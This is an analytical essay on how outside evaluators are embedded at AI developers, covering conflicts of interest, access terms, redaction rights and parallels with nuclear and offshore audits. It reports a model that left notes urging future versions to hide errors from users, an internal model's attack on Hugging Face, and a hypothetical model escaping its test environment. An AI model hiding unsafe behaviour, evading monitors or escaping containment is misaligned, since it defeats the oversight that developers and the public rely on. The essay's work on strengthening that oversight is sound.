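In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Its researchers are to use Goodfire's own software to examine OpenAI's models during training.

OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi summarises in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. That counts in its favour, because people who only wanted OpenAI's money could have taken it. But OpenAI's interest shows how much Goodfire's owners might gain from a later offer, and OpenAI would presumably pay less for a firm it had fallen out with.

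Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make the models safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. To thezvi, this looks much like contract work. There is nothing wrong with hiring a specialist to fix problems, and the possibility of a sale matters less if the public is not relying on the specialist's verdict. But OpenAI presents the four assessments as a way of meeting its pledge to work with independent evaluators.

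Goodfire also has a tie to one of OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He does not claim that Anthropic controls the firm, and it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its stake. If it does, it could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, while Goodfire's other owners might benefit from a favorable one. Readers should know about both ties. OpenAI has said that AI companies and assessors should disclose conflicts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

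### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has proposed rules in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed the document on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

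One proposal is that embedded evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The most advanced developers should not own, govern or have other significant commercial business with the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on what they find, and their funding should continue if their findings are unflattering.

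Accenture would probably fail the rule on other business, because a partnership with Anthropic that involves 30,000 employees is hard to call insignificant. Anthropic could still reply that the partnership is not "significant" for a company of Accenture's size, since the letter does not define the word.

The ban on rewards that depend on findings is weaker than it may seem, because it allows a developer to pay a fixed fee. The factories in Gujarat did not need to promise auditors more money for a clean report, because an auditor could see that a factory with a bad report might hire somebody else the next year. The signatories' demand for secure funding is therefore essential, but they do not say who should provide the money.

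The evaluators who signed have an interest in the letter's proposal that every leading developer embed several evaluation organisations, since it would create more work for them. This interest does not make their rules wrong, and most of the rules would restrict the evaluators themselves.

### What AEF-1 requires

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of more detailed conditions. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed this voluntary standard on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their findings.

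Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question on whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, sometimes asks companies to pay for an assessment. It states in each public report whether it received this funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results.

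Bak-Coleman argues the standard has serious gaps. Its question about employment covers only jobs that overlap with the evaluation, so a reviewer could answer "no" if she had left the developer last month or was considering an offer from it. He says one evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.

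The answer on the checklist was correct, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. Evaluators who follow AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts can therefore reveal ones that no specific question covers. But a reviewer should not assess a company while it is deciding whether to hire her. It would have been better to give the evaluator's work to a colleague until the talks ended.

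He gives two other examples. The researcher Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI and contributed to its published safety information on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its report about four developers, including OpenAI. METR had announced that he came from OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omitted his recent job there. Readers may have to search several websites to learn about such conflicts, though none of these cases shows that a conflict changed a finding.

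Mixed review teams could improve their conflict-of-interest rules by borrowing from medical and scientific publishing. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations also count ties to companies whose products compete with the one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. A mixed review team could apply the same rule to an outsider who used to work for a rival of Larch's developer. She could explain how other companies monitor their models but leave the final judgement to her colleagues.

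Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and donors with stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Disclosing a donor's investments would be straightforward, but a rule about friendships would be much harder to write. A team could at least require reviewers to recuse themselves from judging a close friend's work.

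### Matching remedies to ties

The remedies that people propose most often work on different conflicts, so a developer would need several of them.

| Remedy | Ties it can cut | Ties it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that pays reviewers | Direct payment by the reviewed developer | Other business, need for access, hopes of a job |
| Assignment by a third body | Selection by the developer | Friendships, shared funders, hopes of a job |
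| Rotation | Familiarity and reliance on one long contract | Hopes of a job or a purchase |
| Cooling-off period | Recent employment and imminent job offers | Payment, other business, old friendships |
| Second check | None, but it can expose a biased finding | Any tie that both reviewers share |

Koivula and Tlaie describe a pooled fund to which each leading AI company could contribute, for example, 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. Based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

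This would cut both the reviewed developer's payments to its reviewer and its power to choose a lenient one. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should convene the nonprofit's founding members and provide its initial funding. Competing developers may still share an interest in lenient reviews. The nonprofit would be more independent if the companies committed their contributions for several years and had no vote on which assessors it approved.

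Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be difficult where only two or three organisations understand a subject. The nonprofit could still draw at random among them, or choose the one with the fewest ties. If only one organisation is qualified, assignment by a third body hardly affects who does the work, but it stops the developer from replacing that organisation after a harsh report.

Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors who work with a single company. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed measures with evaluators that include a ban on embedding at two developers at once. The ban would protect trade secrets and reduce conflicts between rivals. It could also make dependence on one company more common, because an evaluator with only one developer to study has more to lose by offending it. Applying the ban only to individual staff would protect most secrets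 while letting their organisation work with other developers.

Cooling-off periods work best for conflicts created by the prospect of a job with the developer. A review contract could forbid the developer to hire a reviewer for a year after she finishes, and require her to report any approach about a job before then. But an engineer who might want to work for a leading developer would hesitate to join a review on those terms, and qualified people are already scarce. A similar rule could apply to whole firms. For instance, OpenAI could promise not to buy Goodfire for two years after the assessment.

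A second reviewer helps guard against biases that nobody knows about, such as the ones Moore and colleagues found, but only if that reviewer does not share the first one's ties. Staff, donors and board members overlap across the field. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to advise Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company. METR would still catch many mistakes if it checked Transluce, but an accountant or an engineer from another safety-critical industry might question assumptions that both organisations accept.

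Under all of these remedies, reviewers still need the developer to give them access. Even if an independent fund chose and paid the reviewers of Larch, the developer could respond to their first harsh report by denying them access to the next model. The developer could agree in advance to admit whomever the fund sends and to let the fund rule on any objection. The reviewers would then have less to fear from reporting what they found.

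## Access to staff and records, and the right to publish

The terms of reviewers' access to a developer limit what they can find and what they can tell the public. Two programmes that began in autumn 2026 differ widely on these terms. On 15 October Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access to its systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The heads of both companies had promised such access in September.

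People who test models usually describe access by how much of the model a tester can see. With black-box access she sees only its answers, and with white-box access she can examine the numbers and calculations inside it. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when she can also read the model's written reasoning. These terms leave out much of what a process review needs, such as incident records, internal messages and conversations with staff. They also leave out the right to publish, and a reviewer may be allowed to read a document but not quote it.

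### The terms before October

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in the summer under restrictive terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

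The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. It was published on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

Reuters reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that Reuters's account did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could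 disclose whether it had made major redactions. If that is OpenAI's standard practice, the summer exercise seems to have been an exception.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another of METR's October requests, that outside researchers should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure of "an employee studying similar questions". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the quoted standard is useful because it compares outsiders with employees who do the same kind of work, rather than with the average member of staff.

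### The two programmes side by side

Anthropic announced its agreement the day after METR's proposal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describe the agreement's terms. Of OpenAI's four agreements, Apollo's has the most detailed public terms, which thezvi quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises.

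| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems and records | Tools and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on four agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
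| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Internal messaging | Not specified in press reports | None |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories; METR can question redactions in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
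| Who decides on publication | METR | Apollo, except that it cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Compliance with the developer's own commitments | Safety practices are within METR's remit | Not part of the assessment |

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may also publish without approval and challenge redactions in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

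Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. This is partly reasonable, because new evaluators have not yet shown that they can keep secrets. But evaluators who hope to publish without approval later also have a reason to make their first reports agreeable to Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing its criteria for lifting the approval requirement and basing them on how evaluators handle confidential information.

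At OpenAI, the other three assessors have narrower or vaguer tasks than Apollo. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can set its own priorities within that run and will see transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model from different stages of training. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work on the training run covers less than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

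Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough and cover the right things. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal model. Goodfire will have close to white-box access for its work with OpenAI's researchers.

### Four claims about subversion

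Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. According to UA.News, OpenAI had found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
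- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims depend on one another. If nobody has seen Larch attempt subversion inside its developer, it may never have tried, or the monitors may have been unable to detect an attempt. Evidence for the last claim therefore makes the third more convincing. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

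A conventional tester could not have obtained much of this evidence. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a "training-run assessment", in which outsiders study versions of a model from different stages of training, the tasks and rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI has agreed to provide much of this material, including records of changes that staff made during training. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research, gives an example of why this material is useful. If a model does well in a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the developer trained it for that test.

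When an assessment is built around agreed claims, readers know what the assessors were trying to establish, and the developer has a reason not to drop an inconvenient question halfway through. However, problems outside the claims may go unexamined. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as hoping that the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". They are more likely to do so if they can follow a lead beyond the models and periods that OpenAI approved in advance.

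### Approved staff and no Slack

OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may hold substantive conversations. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not selected.

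Suppose 400 people at Larch's developer work on matters relevant to safety, eight of them know about a serious fault, and the developer approves 20 of the 400 for interview. If it picks the 20 at random, there is only a one-in-three chance that any of them knows about the fault. A manager who wants to hide the fault may be able to pick 20 people who don't know about it. The right to request other interviewees helps only if the assessors already know whom to request, or can request many people without explaining why.

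An employee who is not on the list also has to accept that her employer will learn about the conversation before it properly starts. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, she could reasonably decide to say nothing. A better rule would let any employee speak privately to the assessors about the subjects in the agreement, and list a few topics she must not discuss. Anthropic's instructions to its staff come close to this.

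Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. She presumably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's descriptions of those two assessments mention researchers who can provide context. She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Staff messages are useful to reviewers because people often mention a problem informally before anyone records it. An engineer at Larch's developer might write to a colleague, "The copies are leaving notes again, probably nothing." If she never files a report, that message may be the only evidence that anybody noticed. Reviewers who could search these messages would also depend less on the memory and courage of the people they interview.

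OpenAI has good reasons to hesitate before opening every message to outsiders. Staff discuss illnesses, job offers and trade secrets on the same service, and some might move their franker conversations elsewhere if they knew reviewers were reading. OpenAI could instead open the channels that deal with monitoring, testing and incidents, as long as the reviewers can see the full list of channels and ask for others. Having an independent person search the messages and pass on only the relevant ones would be slower but protect privacy better.

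### When a developer declines to attest

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In METR's first review of Anthropic, reviewers used the attestations in the assurance checklist to determine what they could rely on, whereas OpenAI's attestations can also affect what Apollo may publish.

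Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that somebody switched off one of Larch's monitors for nine days in March to speed up a training run. The assessors cannot check the monitor's logs because the developer has withheld them for security reasons, so they ask the developer to attest to the engineer's statement, and it declines. In their report, the assessors are allowed to say that the developer declined to attest to information from staff and that they therefore cannot be sure the monitoring was continuous, but not that an engineer described a nine-day gap.

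A developer's refusal to attest to a statement does not prove that it is hiding something. The statement may be false, perhaps because the engineer mistook a planned test for a real gap, and an honest company would also decline to attest to it. The company may also be unable to establish what happened, or may consider the details secret.

A reader who knew roughly what a refusal concerned could learn a lot from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she begins by thinking there is a 10 percent chance of a serious gap in monitoring. If there was a gap, an employee would tell the assessors half the time, and the developer would refuse to confirm 80 percent of these true reports. If there was no gap, an employee would mistakenly report one 5 percent of the time, and the developer would always refuse to confirm it. The chance of a true report that is refused is then 10% × 50% × 80%, or 4 percent,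 and the chance of a false report that is refused is 90% × 5%, or 4.5 percent. After learning of a refusal, the reader should therefore put the chance of a gap at 4 ÷ 8.5, or about 47 percent.

That is a large increase from 10 percent, but it comes entirely from the engineer's report. If the reader had learned only of the report, she should have put the chance at 53 percent. The refusal lowers that chance slightly, because the developer refuses to confirm false reports more often than true ones. If it confirmed every true report, a refusal would mean that the engineer was wrong. How alarming a refusal is therefore depends on how candid the reader thinks the developer is, which is partly what she hoped to learn from the assessment.

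In practice she will know less than this, because the report may describe the subject only in general terms. OpenAI could make its refusals much more informative by giving one of three reasons: the statement is false, the company cannot establish whether it is true, or the matter is confidential. A developer could still lie, but a false reason in a signed document would be riskier for it than an unexplained refusal.

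Another drawback of the rule is that a request for an attestation may expose the employee. The assessors could hide the source by including the question in a long list that covers every monitor and every month. They would need to send such lists routinely, or the list would look suspicious.

OpenAI has a fair reason to want some control over such statements. Employees can be mistaken, and a published rumour could damage the company or a colleague who has no chance to reply. Reviewers in other fields handle this by looking for a document or a second witness and giving the organisation time to correct errors. Apollo may also publish what it can establish independently, so the rule would do little harm if Apollo had wide access to records. But the rule is much more restrictive because Apollo can interview only approved people, has no access to Slack, and can be refused records.

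### What a redaction can hide

Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove the evidence behind them, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo might therefore report that training had rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, but be unable to show which rewards did so. Readers could not check the finding and would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark where its conclusions draw on evidence that is not public, which helps readers separate what they could verify from what they have to take on trust. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI has allowed Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which the company's critics have already used.

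Anthropic's right to redact METR's work is narrower, but it can still cover matters important to safety, such as model architecture. If Larch's developer adopted an architecture that revealed less of the model's reasoning, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, METR would want to explain how the architecture weakened the monitors. It might be able to publish only that they had become weaker, and if it had no access to details of the architecture, it might not know why.

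The exception for legally privileged information could matter most after an incident. Companies often ask lawyers to lead internal investigations, and some of the interviews and notes may be privileged. METR could then be unable to see the fullest account of who ignored a warning. Anthropic could partly solve this by keeping ordinary incident records separate from legal advice, so that reviewers can always see the records.

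A developer can also influence a report without redacting its conclusions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed nonpublic information. The researchers said the main findings stayed the same. Even so, a finding on page one attracts more attention than the same finding on page 30. If reviewers published a list of the changes the developer requested, readers could judge whether those changes mattered.

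### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics think the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all when Altman had already committed publicly. All three researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

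According to thezvi, the access is nothing like an employee's, because the engagements are short, the interviewees are selected and the assessors have no Slack access. OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House document that six developers signed, and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Nathan Calvin, another critic, still considers the agreements reasonable collaborations, and thezvi is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to.

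OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The list of training records open to Apollo supports her claim. On the terms Apollo has described, the assessors also have considerably more freedom to publish than the researchers who visited in the summer. OpenAI has planned a longer assessment by Transluce for early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

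The reply about standards is only partly convincing, because the lack of an official standard explains why the two programmes differ but not why OpenAI agreed to something different from what it had promised. As RBC-Ukraine points out, the White House document gives no clear instructions on how to carry out reviews. But Altman chose the comparison with employees himself, and it has an ordinary meaning. By November OpenAI could also have used METR's October proposal or Anthropic's published terms as a model.

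The phrase needs a clearer definition. A new salesperson and a senior safety researcher are both employees, but they have different access, and neither can open every file. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is better, because a reviewer can ask what those teams can see and check whether she has the same access. OpenAI could make a similar comparison and publish a short list of the differences.

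Apollo also wanted more access than it got. Eight days before the agreement, Apollo Research published a post whose summary, on its *About Apollo* page, refers to the "persistent, deep access" that evaluators need to verify claims about subversion. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs access equal to an employee's, including records that a developer might prefer to hide. It nevertheless accepted a four-month pilot, which it calls an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Refusing would have left the public with no assessment, but accepting lets OpenAI say that outsiders are inside the company. The compromise is defensible if Apollo publishes the pilot's limits prominently and is prepared to refuse a second round on the same terms.

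### The developers' case for secrecy

AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. A method that makes training much cheaper may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, and an evaluator will still know it at her next assignment. Both companies are seeking enormous valuations, so a leak could be very expensive. Secrecy can also protect the public, since the details of a weak safeguard may help an attacker.

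Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its defences, which include restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. These measures reduce the danger, but an evaluator that works with several leading developers is still an attractive target because it may hold secrets from all of them.

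These concerns justify some of the restrictions much better than others. Requiring the evaluator to use a company laptop in the company's offices keeps documents off her own network without hiding anything from her. An escort who opens doors and keeps devices in the building does little harm. The companies have also discussed having their staff observe embedded teams at work, which would do real damage if the observer sat in on interviews.

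The need for secrecy is also a stronger reason to restrict publication than to restrict access. METR could read the full evidence about how Larch escaped its test environment and publish only the fact that it escaped. But when a fact is both commercially valuable and important to safety, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its commercial value, and reviewers may underestimate it. Reuters' sources say this overlap already leads to arguments. An independent lawyer or public official with the right clearance could read the disputed passage and state publicly whether removing it changes the report's meaning. Neither the reviewers nor the developer would then automatically win the dispute.

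According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection against sanctions by the companies. Protection matters because even a reviewer who has done nothing wrong may fear that the developer will accuse her of leaking secrets. A contract should therefore define confidential information before the review starts and specify who decides whether she disclosed it.

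### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the comparison makes Anthropic look worse. He points out that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. Six people with employee-level access have as many documents to go through as an employee does, and they also have to design their own tests. Krell considers the programme a pilot and wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

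Suppose Larch's developer produces 200 relevant documents every working day, and one reviewer working full time can read 20 carefully. Six reviewers who spend half their time reading would get through 60, or 30 percent. The team would need another way to examine the rest.

AI could do some of the reading, but its analysis can be unreliable. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Reviewers can use AI to find documents worth reading, but they need to check a sample of what it discards.

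A small team with wide access can draw its own sample of records and look closely at the worst incidents instead of reading everything. Six people could probably investigate a few processes well, provided they state which ones they left out.

Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and extra staff would not change that. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier, so no other outsider has the access to notice what it misses. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic than Krell, calling the agreement "the best news I've seen all week" and hoping that it becomes standard. The agreement goes further than anything OpenAI has offered, and Anthropic could strengthen it by admitting a second organisation on the same terms.

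### Checking the developer's own promises

The two programmes differ most in what the outside reviewers are meant to examine. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it could investigate whether staff follow the company's safety framework. Anthropic separately commissions a yearly procedural check, but METR, with its wider access, might find a breach that the check would miss.

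Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors will see much technical evidence, but little about who made decisions or whether they followed the rules. They might learn that a monitor can detect dangerous reasoning, but not whether the engineer on call responds to it. Apollo's records of changes during training and Transluce's planned follow-up could each provide part of the answer, although neither assessment is designed to test compliance.

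Trade secrets are a poor reason for this gap. An assessor needs the times of alerts and pauses to check OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and OpenAI could share them without revealing anything about how it builds its models.

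## Leadership, timing and follow-up in hazardous industries

AI developers have only just begun to admit embedded evaluators, but the US Navy has audited the safety of its submarines since 1963, and American nuclear plants have sent staff to review one another since the 1980s. Both have had decades to learn who should lead a review, when it should happen, and how to make an organisation fix what the reviewers find.

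### Peer reviews at nuclear plants

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was formed after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. The power companies pay for its services, and their chief executives sit on its board.

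An organisation that answers to the companies it reviews has a reason to be lenient. But nuclear companies also have a reason to want strict reviews, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, attributes the companies' support for INPO to this shared risk. AI developers share some of this risk, as the scrutiny of the whole industry after the Hugging Face breach showed. However, a developer might also win customers from a rival that has had an accident, which gives it less reason to help that rival improve.

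*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how a WANO review worked. The team had a leader, a deputy and usually two reviewers for each area, such as maintenance or radiation protection. They came from other nuclear plants and received only their expenses. After a week of training, they spent a week watching people work and another turning their observations into findings. They asked "so what" about each observation, to separate dangerous habits from unusual ones. They also met the plant's representatives every day to check that they had understood what they saw. Finally, the leader presented the report to the station manager and the company's chief executive.

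WANO's reports are confidential. Wahlström and colleagues argue that confidentiality makes people more open, and that public reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency tend to be diplomatic. But WANO's team leaders also softened blunt statements, so a confidential report is not necessarily frank.

A leader who has run a similar plant knows which shortcuts its staff are tempted to take, perhaps from having taken them herself, but she may also regard some of them as normal. Wahlström and colleagues suggested that WANO occasionally include people from airlines, hospitals or the offshore industry, who would be more likely to question habits that all nuclear plants share.

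WANO's reviewers come from outside the plant's organisation, but some other nuclear reviews include an insider, called a host peer. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, did this when it assessed how well its members had followed a set of industry recommendations. Each team had a leader from the South Texas Project, two people from other stations and a host peer from the station under review. The teams found that one recommendation conflicted with the industry's approach to training. The alliance raised this with INPO, which resolved it "in the industry's favor". This may have corrected a bad rule or weakened a good one, so a review team that wants to change a standard should publish its reasons.

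### An outside leader for offshore audits

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a major oil spill. That October the US government required offshore operators to have a safety and environmental management system. At first, operators could use their own qualified employees to audit the system, according to the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs*. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), changed this in 2013. Since June 2015 an independent, accredited firm has had to lead each audit, as Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* explains.

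Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the audit team's leader must work for or represent the auditing firm and have no affiliation with the operator. The other members can come from either organisation. An amendment in June 2026 updated the industry standards that the rule relies on and kept the requirement for an outside leader. BSEE (2025) also listed a plan for a further revision, known as SEMS III.

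This is a much closer model for a mixed team at an AI developer than a WANO review is, because company staff can do the work under an outsider's direction. But the rule doesn't limit how many of them can be on the team. If Larch's developer supplied seven of the eight members, the leader could be completely independent and still depend on insiders for nearly all her information. An operator can also choose a lenient firm, although the firm must be accredited by a BSEE-approved body.

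BSEE receives the operator's audit plan at least 30 days before the audit and can change the list of facilities. This lets the company prepare without letting it decide what the auditors see. An outside body could likewise replace a public product on an AI developer's list with a model that staff use internally.

### Fixed dates, milestones and incidents

WANO's peer reviews, which built on INPO's earlier ones, began as a voluntary pilot in 1991. They are now mandatory for members, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO's *Peer review* gives the usual interval as four years, with a follow-up after two. Offshore operators have a full audit every three years, or every year if they are drilling exploratory wells in the Arctic. Even a year would be a long time between reviews at an AI developer.

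INPO also monitors plants continuously. It collects the same data from each plant and gives more attention to those that perform badly. Just under 70 percent of plants are now in the category that needs the least attention. The U.S. Navy says it may also audit a command more often if the command shows specific deficiencies. Both approaches put reviewers where they are most needed, but a system that relies on data from the reviewed organisation may reward that organisation for reporting fewer problems. Reviewers at Larch's developer would need to treat a sudden fall in alerts as a reason to investigate.

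Reviews can also be timed to a milestone. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes reviews of whether a new nuclear unit is ready to start safely. Offshore operators must do their own review before starting up a new or significantly modified facility. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a review before a major training run or before staff start using a model internally. A review just before public release could come too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

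BSEE can also order an additional offshore audit, at the operator's expense, after an accident or when its inspections raise concerns. Such reviews are most useful if they do not have to wait for serious harm. Offshore operators must also investigate incidents that could have had serious consequences, even if nobody was hurt. For an AI developer, an agent reaching the internet without permission would be a reasonable trigger for a review, whether or not it then breaks into anything.

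BSEE's own visits can be random, which limits how much people can prepare, as with unannounced hospital inspections. Random visits work less well for a full review, which requires months of records and interviews with people who may be travelling. An AI developer could combine a full review at an agreed time with short, unannounced checks of one or two procedures.

INPO has also changed the schedule of its reviews. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial in which the full team spent a week at the plant, then a week back in Atlanta studying the material and starting to write. A smaller team then returned to the plant to validate the findings. A week away from their hosts may help reviewers notice if they have been too sympathetic, and the return visit gives plant staff a chance to correct mistakes in the findings.

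### How the Navy audits its own headquarters

The American submarine Thresher sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy created its SUBSAFE programme less than two months later. According to SpaceRef, the programme's requirements changed 37 times over the next 11 years before the Navy set them out in a manual. The programme is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure the crew can recover if it floods.

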